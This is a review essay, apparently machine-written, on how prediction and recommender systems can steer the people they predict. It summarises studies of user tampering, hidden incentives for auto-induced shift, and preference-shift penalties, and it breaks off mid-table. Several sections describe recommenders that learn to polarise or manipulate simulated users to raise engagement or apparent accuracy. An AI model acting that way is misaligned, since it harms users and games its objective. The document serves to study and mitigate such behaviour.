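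Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a more general version of the insurer's problem. They ask how well a model will work on a whole population if engineers trained it on a sample of people who had already reacted to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true and everyone else does the opposite. For example, a navigation company might test a new model in San Francisco, where drivers do what it predicts, and then release it to the whole Bay Area, where other drivers do the opposite.

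Rodemann and colleagues proved upper limits on the gap between a model's error in the sample and its error in the population. These limits generally grow with the share of the sample that reacts to the model, so the more a model changes people, the less its engineers can safely conclude from data about them. The model that the engineers fitted before anyone reacted has the best guarantee, although later data can help them estimate how many people will react.

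Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Rodemann and colleagues treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigned people to job training. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's error on job seekers in general would exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.30. Of this, 0.01 allowed for chance variation in the sample and 0.29 for the reactions, even though only 3% of people were counted as reacting. The allowance is large, since a forecast of 50% for everyone scores only 0.69 on this measure of error (log loss). The calculation illustrates the method but does not measure real steering, because they had no record of predictions that a job centre had used.

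### Harm to people whom the model calls high-risk

In the worked example, the intervention happened to make drivers safer. But because the formula squares the sum of effect and bias, an intervention that cancels the bias reduces the error whether it raises or lowers app use. Another group might use the app 10 times a week at the wheel while the model predicts 13. The bias is then −3, and the platform can cancel it by sending more notifications. The error again falls from 14 to 3, but these drivers now use the app 30% more often at the wheel.

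This also works against the buyer, since an insurer wants fewer accidents. The same conflict arises whenever someone buys a prediction to prevent what it predicts. Shmueli and Tafti give the example of a stress-reduction app that buys predictions of which users are at risk of mental illness. The platform selling the predictions could make them look accurate by making the high-risk users more unwell.

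A Warwick Business School article for managers, by Pietro Micheli and Shmueli, describes a commercial version, also hypothetical. Amazon could sell predictions of who will buy a product to the businesses that trade on its site. It could then make those predictions more accurate by promoting the product less to customers it had predicted were unlikely to buy, and the seller would lose sales. Micheli and Shmueli advise buyers of predictions to ask how a platform achieved its accuracy, and whether it influenced the people whose behaviour it predicted.

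### Steering that nobody asked for

In the driver example, the platform trains a program specifically to close the gap between behaviour and prediction. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether steering could also emerge when engineers train a system only to predict well. A distributional shift is a change in the pattern of data a model meets, compared with its training data. The paper calls the shift "auto-induced" when the system's own outputs cause it.

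A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users click on, or by changing who uses it. Suppose a news site has 100 users and predicts the clicks of 50 of them with 90% accuracy and the other 50 with 50% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If 40 of the less predictable users leave because the recommendations annoy them, its accuracy rises to 83%, even though it is no better at predicting any user's clicks and nobody's interests have changed.

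Auto-induced shift can also be desirable. A collision-warning system is meant to prevent crashes, and when it does, it changes its own data. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with shifts that improve a system's score in ways its designers did not intend.

They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. For example, a model could get a perfect score by memorising the answers to its final test. Engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test answers out of the training data.

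Ordinary training tends to hide incentives to steer people. Each step adjusts the model to fit data that engineers have already collected, and does not reward predictions for making later data easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

### A test with two numbers

The first experiment was a "unit test", a problem so simple that a model should easily find the trick if its training reveals the incentive. In each round, the model predicts two random numbers, X and Y. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for X, Y will be exactly 0 in the next round instead of varying.

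Suppose X and Y both have a variance of 1. A model that always predicts 0 for both has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. If it always predicts just over 0.5 for X, its error on X rises to about 1.25 in each round, but its error on Y in the following round disappears. Its total error per round therefore falls by more than a third.

Models that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way almost always passed the test, meaning they did not learn the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of copies with duplicates of the best 20% and randomly changes the training settings. With large populations, the models often failed the test. Some copies happened to predict more than 0.5 for X, which reduced their error on Y and made the method more likely to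 duplicate them. Such copies are more likely to appear in large populations, and short intervals give the method more chances to duplicate them.

Steering appeared even when the method compared copies after every round, although a copy would seem to need several rounds between comparisons to benefit from its earlier sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because copies change slowly. A copy that predicts a high X in this round probably did so in the last round too, so its Y is already easy to predict when the method measures its error.

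In a second unit test, a program plays a game against its own previous choice. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training again led many programs to cooperate.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed this test without any population. In 10 of 30 runs, the program learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the starting conditions favoured cooperation. The method keeps a running average of the reward for each choice. Because the program seldom switches, it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and defects just after defecting, when they are lower. Cooperation can therefore have the higher average even though defecting would always bring more immediate reward.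 So training a system to value only immediate reward does not guarantee that it won't learn to influence the future.

Population-based training resembles how engineers choose the version of a recommender that gets the most clicks. Both can favour systems that steer users, even if nobody plans it. The resemblance is loose, because a company may test a version for only a few weeks, which may be too short to change users much.

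### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In each round, a user arrived, the recommender chose the top article, and the user clicked on something. Users became more interested in whatever kind of article they saw at the top. The more a type of user liked the top article, the more likely users of that type were to return.

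The researchers compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training and repeated the experiment 20 times. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, the site usually had only one type of user left.

Some of this could have happened because population-based training produced better recommenders, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those with population-based training had changed their users more than the others when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was below that. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

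The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase how much users' interests change, even when the measure of success stays the same. The pattern was similar across various settings, as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than individual interests did. The simulation cannot show that real recommenders change people's interests, because the researchers wrote those changes into it. They call it "an extremely crude representation of reality".

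### Moving models between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that trains several models in separate copies of the same environment and moves each model to a different copy after every round. In the test with two numbers, a model that predicts a high X is still penalised for it, but the model that takes its place gets the Y that is easier to predict. Steering therefore helps a competitor, which removes the advantage that led population-based training to favour steering.

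This brought steering in the unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was in the cooperation game, where programs in a population of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the method compared them after every round.

In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. Krueger and colleagues believe the method does not suit this problem, because the copies of the site come to have different users. A recommender that has adapted to one group then has to serve another, for whom different recommendations may be best.

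More generally, context swapping removes the advantage of steering but does not prevent a system from changing people by accident. In the news simulation, every article at the top of the page made users more interested in its topic, whatever the recommender's incentives were. The method also requires groups of users who do not influence one another, and finding them would be a problem on a real platform.

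### Evidence from real platforms

Companies already have the tools they would need for predict-then-modify. Shmueli and Tafti note that Google Analytics, a service for website owners, predicts which recent visitors will buy something within seven days and which will stop visiting. Facebook has sold advertisers predictions of customer loyalty. Platforms also use reinforcement learning to influence behaviour, for instance to make people more likely to click on a notification.

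Platforms can influence behaviour on a large scale. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down the page changed its traffic by as much as 66%. But the experiment measures a platform's ability to steer people, and a company could steer people without making its predictions more accurate.

None of this shows that a company has pushed people towards its predictions to make them look accurate. Shmueli and Tafti say their aim was not to offer new evidence, and Krueger and colleagues tested only simulations. Outsiders would need a real platform's past predictions and the outcomes to investigate it, but Rodemann and colleagues note that such records are usually unavailable.

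Even those records might not be enough. If a platform always gives the same score to people with the same data, and the score changes smoothly as the data change, outsiders generally cannot tell whether high-scoring people behaved differently because of their scores or because of the traits that led to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that outsiders can separate the two effects if the platform has varied its predictions at random in a suitable way. People with the same traits would then have received different scores, and any difference in their behaviour would show the effect of the score.

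## Does training for engagement reward changing what users want?

In the simulated news site, the recommenders learned only to predict clicks, and the incentive to change users came from how the researchers selected among them. Some platforms use reinforcement learning to increase each user's total engagement (clicks, likes, watch time) over days or weeks. This training rewards a recommendation for every later click it makes more likely, and the reward is the same whether the recommendation served the user's existing tastes or caused a preference shift, a change in what the user wants.

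### States, actions and rewards

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the usual design, which has five parts:

- **State:** the system's records about the user, such as the number of clicks on each category of article in the past hour, six hours and day.
- **Action:** the item or set of items that the system recommends.
- **Reward:** a number that depends on the response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
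- **Transition function:** the chance that a given recommendation in a given state will lead to each possible next state.
- **Discount factor (γ):** the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If it is 1, all clicks count equally.

Training searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward.

The user's interests are not on this list. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. But a system can still gain reward by changing an interest it doesn't represent, because the change affects later clicks and training credits those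 clicks to earlier recommendations.

### Fewer clicks now, more clicks later

Suppose a site makes two recommendations to someone who clicks on local news 50% of the time and on political commentary 30% of the time. Seeing one piece of commentary gives this person a taste for it, which raises the second figure to 80%. The expected rewards are

local news twice: 0.5 + 0.5γ

commentary twice: 0.3 + 0.8γ

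A system that counts only the next click (γ = 0) recommends local news. If both clicks count equally (γ = 1), commentary is the better choice, with 1.1 clicks to local news's 1.0. Commentary becomes better once γ exceeds two-thirds. By recommending it, the site loses 0.2 of a click once and gains 0.3 on every later recommendation, so over ten recommendations with γ = 1 it would get 7.5 clicks instead of 5.

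### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions or preferences as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They distinguish between systems that could learn to do this and systems that do it. Tampering is learnable if recommendations can change the user's interests in a way that raises the expected reward. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

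They tested this on a simulated site that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest.

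Some research has found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The simulation therefore assumes that each article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. If each opposing article raised this chance by a fifth, four of them would take the strong left user from 40% to the limit. The site would then get about 20 clicks from 30 recommendations, compared with 12 if it recommended only left-wing articles and the user never changed.

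Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999, then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mainly recommended left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

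A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still repeatedly led to tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. But about a third of the simple policy's random recommendations came from the opposing side, so it probably polarised users too, as a side effect.

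The simulation shows that tampering can be the best policy when users respond in this way. It is weaker evidence about whether a commercial system would discover that policy, because Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best policy eventually. Large platforms need methods based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

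A company could try to predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose the following method:

1. Collect records of the lists of items that earlier recommenders displayed and the items that users chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's preferences from these records. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to choose each item. Training adjusts the inferred preferences until the formula predicts people's actual choices.
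3. Have the new recommender produce a list for a user, simulate the user's choice, add both to the user's history, and repeat.

The researchers then judge the predicted shift against two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random, which they call "natural" preference shifts. For each item a user chooses under the new recommender, they calculate how engaging the user would have found it with each set of baseline preferences. These scores will be low if the recommender has changed the user's tastes a great deal. To penalise such shifts, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of both scores and ordinary engagement.

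They tested the method on simulated users so they could compare its estimates with the truth. These users gradually adopt the tastes they expect the site to satisfy, an idea from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with certain tastes also choose more consistently, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the total engagement from each recommender, judged by three sets of preferences.

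| Recommender | Actual preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but from items that would not have appealed to the same people at the start. With the penalty, it got the highest sum, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, to below even that of the ordinary short-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

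These figures come from recommenders that trained on the simulated users themselves. When the researchers trained them on the neural network's imitation of those users instead, the penalised system still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly but greatly underestimated how much the unpenalised one had changed the simulated users.

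The method may work less well outside the simulation. It needs a good formula for how people choose, and real preferences also change with people's beliefs about the world, but the simulated users had no such beliefs. The researchers also designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change what users want. Random recommendations may be a poor baseline, because in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation they would polarise people, and the method would count that polarisation as natural.

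### Would a shorter horizon solve the problem?

The incentive comes from counting later clicks, so one possible remedy is to count only immediate ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find that this helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. They extend the standard design so that the reward function, which scores each action, depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change these.

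In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that looks only one step ahead would not expose him. A short horizon also prevents any influence that takes more steps than the system can plan for. Conversely, Carroll and colleagues proved a result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change in preferences. If the change permanently raises the average reward, then over a long enough horizon, making the change always increases the system's total reward.

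But a short horizon can also hide the harmful effects of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. A system rewarded only for today's click will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Preferences can also shift when nothing in the training rewards it. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model people whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. They represent tastes and items as arrows of equal length, and measure liking from −1 to 1 by how closely the arrows align. If someone's liking for a kind of video starts at 0.5 and each viewing moves their tastes by a step size of 0.2, it reaches 0.82 after five viewings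 and 0.96 after ten. A site can therefore get almost perfect ratings without planning, by repeating anything the user mildly likes. Dean and Morgenstern also designed an algorithm that keeps tastes almost constant by mixing items whose effects roughly cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough.

Real systems may also fail to find strategies that would increase engagement. A system that learns from logs can't evaluate a sequence of recommendations if the recommender that produced the logs never tried anything like it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a method YouTube tested can learn about a video only if the earlier recommender had some chance of recommending it. Long-term rewards are also noisy, since people may stop visiting a site because of a holiday or a new job. These obstacles make elaborate tampering less likely, but they do little to prevent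 the simple repetition in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

### Which preferences should count?

Some preference shifts are good for people. The numbers in the two-step example could also describe someone who finds jazz difficult at first but grows to love it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it? (2026)* argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, and that what they learn depends on how their experiences vary. For example, someone who has heard jazz only in crowded bars can't tell whether they dislike the music or the crowds. A system that always preserved current preferences would preserve such mistakes.

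Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should serve when a person's preferences change, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving of |
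| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old views or make their later selves miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on them, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Those at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can reward clickbait and makes the system less capable |
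| One set that someone judges to be correct | Somebody must decide which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

One argument for relying on later preferences is that people often judge better with hindsight. Carroll and colleagues test this with the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. She approves of the outcome, though it would have horrified her when she made the request. Training chatbots on people's ratings raises a similar problem, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

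Serving users' earlier preferences seems safer because the system gains nothing by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy, but it can also hold users to preferences that are bad for them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, this objective favours keeping him one, even if he later starts to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

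Another option is to use the preferences that a person would endorse on reflection, for example after correcting for errors in reasoning. This would resolve the examples of Alice and Bob if anyone knew what those preferences were. Engineers would have to decide which changes count as corrections, and they could not determine this from the reward data. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in Bob's example, but not the mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable.

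They conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline. This allows some change without requiring a judgement about each change, although someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits.

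### Excluding reward that comes from changing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid deciding which preferences are best. They call something, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their method trains a system on the reward it would have received if its action had not affected the delicate thing.

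In the two-step example, the user would have clicked on commentary only 30% of the time if the first recommendation had not changed their taste. A path-specific objective therefore scores the second piece of commentary at 0.3 instead of 0.8. With γ = 1, recommending commentary twice gives a total reward of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for local news, so the objective no longer favours creating the new taste.

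The system can still respond to changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. Ordinary training leads the program to push the person into the river. With the path-specific objective, it takes the long path, unless the person has fallen in for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. Recommenders also need to respond to such changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that relied permanently on an old model of someone's tastes would serve them badly if they developed an interest in politics on their own.

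To calculate the reward, engineers must estimate how preferences would have developed without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a trusted recommender as the baseline, assuming a natural pattern of change, or treating preferences as fixed. Beyond a single step, engineers generally cannot identify the effect they need from experiments alone, so they must rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

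Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in the news simulation from the hidden-incentives study. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to try to influence users' loyalty to the site. Each baseline slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

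Interests still drifted, and random recommendations also caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove this.

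### What platforms have disclosed

The clearest public account of long-horizon training comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to shorten the time between a user's visits. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so the gap ten visits later still counts about 60% as much as the next one. For each request, the system decides how much weight to give each of eight models that predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app displays the six videos with the highest combined scores. This control is fairly coarse, since the system can favour videos that people share over videos that they finish, but it cannot pick out a particular video to change someone's tastes.

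Kuaishou has fully launched the system. After about 100 days of a live comparison with an older method, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. These gains are small but large enough to matter to a company of that size.

YouTube has also disclosed a system that turns short-term predictions into lists that directly optimise "long-term user satisfaction" (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*). In the YouTube tests that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers, changes to parts of the recommender altered watch time by less than 1%.

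Other companies pursue long-term goals without full reinforcement learning. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to the kinds of engagement that past data link to long-term satisfaction. Its engineers chose this method because it is simple, stable and low-cost. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also avoids a standard form of reinforcement learning because it is often hard to train and deploy. These methods don't plan a sequence of recommendations, but they can still favour whatever kept people coming back in the past, including changes in their habits.

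X published code for its recommender in January 2026. The recommender ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, according to the news site PPC Land. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, researcher Gregor Wiedemann cautions that the release is less transparent than it may appear, because a large neural network now controls the selection of posts.

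Cai and colleagues measured only how often people came back to Kuaishou, so their results are equally consistent with better recommendations and with a change in what users wanted. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed situation when their preferences can't be observed directly. A platform could do this at the end of a trial by offering both groups the same selection of videos and checking whether their choices differed.

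## How do recommendation loops change what people choose over time?

A recommender can change what people choose even if their tastes stay the same. A site shows someone an item, and the person chooses it partly because it is in front of them. The site records the choice as a preference and, after retraining the recommender, shows the item more often.

Suppose a music site ranks songs by how often people have played them. Song A is first and song B is second, but a listener likes B one and a half times as much as A. People favour items near the top of a list, and one way to model this is to divide each item's appeal by its position raised to the power 0.8. B's appeal is divided by 1.7 because it is in second place, so the listener plays A. That play helps keep A at the top, and another listener with the same tastes will then choose it too. If B slips to fifth place, listeners will have to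 like it 3.6 times as much as A before they choose it.

### Narrower, more alike or more concentrated

A recommendation loop can narrow each person's choices, make people's choices more alike, or concentrate demand on a few popular items. One of these effects can increase while another decreases. Suppose ten people each read four books a year, all by their favourite author, and each has a different favourite. A site then persuades each of them to replace two of these books with one by each of the same two bestselling authors. Each person's reading is now more varied, with three authors instead of one. But any two readers now have two authors in common instead of none, and the two bestselling authors account for half of the books read.

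*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) distinguishes variety within each person's choices from differences between people. In its simulations, recommenders that learned from past choices made people's average genre tastes more alike but hardly changed the range of genres each person chose. Judged only by differences between people, these recommenders would seem to free people from "filter bubbles", even though nobody was exploring more widely.

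### Early models

The rule about list positions comes from an early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018). The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes and a catalogue that gained ten new items each round. In one version the recommenders trained once, and in another they retrained every round. The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar, then calculated how many items both had chosen as a share of the items either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under an ideal recommender that used everyone's true tastes.

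After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but this soon wore off. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one kept making users more alike, without a matching gain in how much they valued what they chose. The users who lost the most value generally overlapped most with their partners. Perhaps these users had unusual tastes that the recommenders predicted poorly.

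The result depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) describes a replication that at first paired users by their true tastes because the researchers had misread the original method. Both pairings are reasonable, but only the original one showed every recommender making users more alike than the ideal recommender did.

Other early models allowed tastes to change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gave a simulated user a level of interest in each item. In the basic case, interest rises by a small step when the user clicks on the item and falls by the same step when the user sees it but does not click. The chance of a click is 50% at a level of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. Someone who starts mildly interested therefore clicks more often than not, which raises their interest and makes further clicks more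 likely.

Jiang and colleagues proved that interest in an item that keeps reappearing will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting point. This requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. If each change in interest is also limited in size, and the average push away from the threshold never fades, interest goes to one extreme and stays there.

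The recommender affects how fast a user's interests become extreme. In a simulation with 100 items, a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests drove them to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn by trial and error, because it kept showing the items the user already liked most. Random recommendations also led to extremes, but much more slowly. The best remedy was to add new items steadily while continuing to experiment with recommendations. This stopped the drift with the trial-and-error recommenders, but the one with perfect information kept repeating old favourites even as the catalogue grew.

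These results depend on how the simulated user behaves. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) found that random fluctuations in interest do not stop the drift, but an occasional loss of interest limits it. Suppose each click raises interest by 0.005 on average, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the user's interest resets to a random starting level. By their formula, average interest then stays below about 0.5, where the chance of a click is 62%. Without resets, 2,000 clicks in a row would raise interest by 10 and make the next click almost certain.

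In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues modelled a more realistic recommender, which uses a person's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. They assumed that people's likes and dislikes are always slightly stronger than the system predicts. With the weakest effect they simulated, when the system predicts a 60% chance that someone will like a video, the true chance is 66%. By the time the system predicts 66%, the true chance has risen to 73%. The predictions never catch up, and they become more extreme with every update. They would stay stable only if they were 50% for every item, and even a slight preference would start them moving again.

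In one simulation, as few as 0.1% of the items were objectionable. The system still found them for users inclined to like them, by way of milder items with similar features. But the model assumes that people never tire of anything, which makes amplification almost inevitable.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test at Facebook on people who had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. They cut these videos' ranking scores by 90% for 37,000 of these people. This group saw fewer such videos than a control group of the same size, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test suggests that the recommender had been showing these people more of the videos than they wanted, but it did not measure whether their tastes had changed.

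### Simulated shoppers and listeners

More recent simulations start from records of real behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The items are product categories, such as vitamins. In each of 24 simulated months, customers made as many purchases as they had in reality. For each purchase, they either picked from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose for themselves. The "adoption rate" is the chance that they used the list. The recommender retrained every month.

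The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly purchases were spread across items. It is 0 if every item sells equally and close to 1 if almost all purchases go to one item. When customers always followed recommendations, their individual purchases were spread more evenly than when they never did, with a Gini coefficient 11% to 35% lower, depending on the algorithm. But across all customers combined, most algorithms made purchases more concentrated.

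LightGCN, a neural network that learns from the links between people and items, had the strongest effect. With full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, so nothing else sold. Customers' purchases overlapped 110% more than with no adoption. With NeuMF, another neural network and the most accurate algorithm in the study, overlap was 33% lower and overall concentration was about the same as without recommendations.

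Earlier researchers found that individuals' choices became more varied while the market became more concentrated, a result known as the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that the paradox comes largely from comparing only the end results of different simulations. They tested eight algorithms on records from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. After two simulated years, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more evenly spread choices, as in the earlier research. Their choices had been more even from the start, but however often people followed recommendations, their choices became less even from month to month.

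Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop. However, they report it at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations. So some of the decline probably comes from the rule simulated customers use to choose for themselves. Under this rule, 40% of their options are things they have often bought before and another 40% are things popular with everyone, so they would tend to repeat their purchases even without a recommender.

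Another weakness of the individual diversity measure is that it covers only items a person has already chosen, so someone who divides their listening equally between two artists gets the same score as someone who divides it equally among fifty. With one algorithm on Last.fm, listeners appeared to diversify only because they spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

Concentration varied with the algorithm and the market. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. On Last.fm, the most popular music gained plays almost entirely from people who already listened to it, so even full adoption raised the overlap between listeners by at most 15%.

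### Restaurants in four American cities

Unlike a streamed song, a restaurant has limited room, and its customers must be able to get there. Each customer also changes whom the others meet. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) included these factors in a simulation of food venues in the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago areas. They used location records from 2016–17 for 4,000 to 8,000 residents of each area, with equal numbers from each of four income groups. They estimated each person's income from their home neighbourhood.

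The simulation covers about three years and works as follows:

1. A resident goes out for food at a time taken from their real schedule.
2. The recommender lists the 20 venues it ranks highest among those within a realistic distance. It leaves out any venue that has already had 1.5 times its usual visits for that week.
3. The resident picks a venue from the list, with a better chance for those with higher scores.
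4. At the end of each week, the recommender retrains on the last four months of visits, including those that followed its own recommendations.

The researchers ran each algorithm again without the fourth step, so it trained only once. The difference between the two versions shows the effect of retraining.

They measured segregation by how unevenly a person's time in venues exposes them to the four income groups:

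segregation = ⅔ × (sum of the four differences between each group's share and 25%)

Meeting all four groups equally scores 0, and meeting only one scores 1. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% differ from an even 25% by 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.27. Boston residents' real visits scored 0.291. The table shows the simulated results for Boston. Accuracy measures, from 0 to 1, how highly the algorithm ranked the venues that people actually went on to visit.

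| The algorithm recommends | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues unvisited, trained once | Venues unvisited, retrained weekly |
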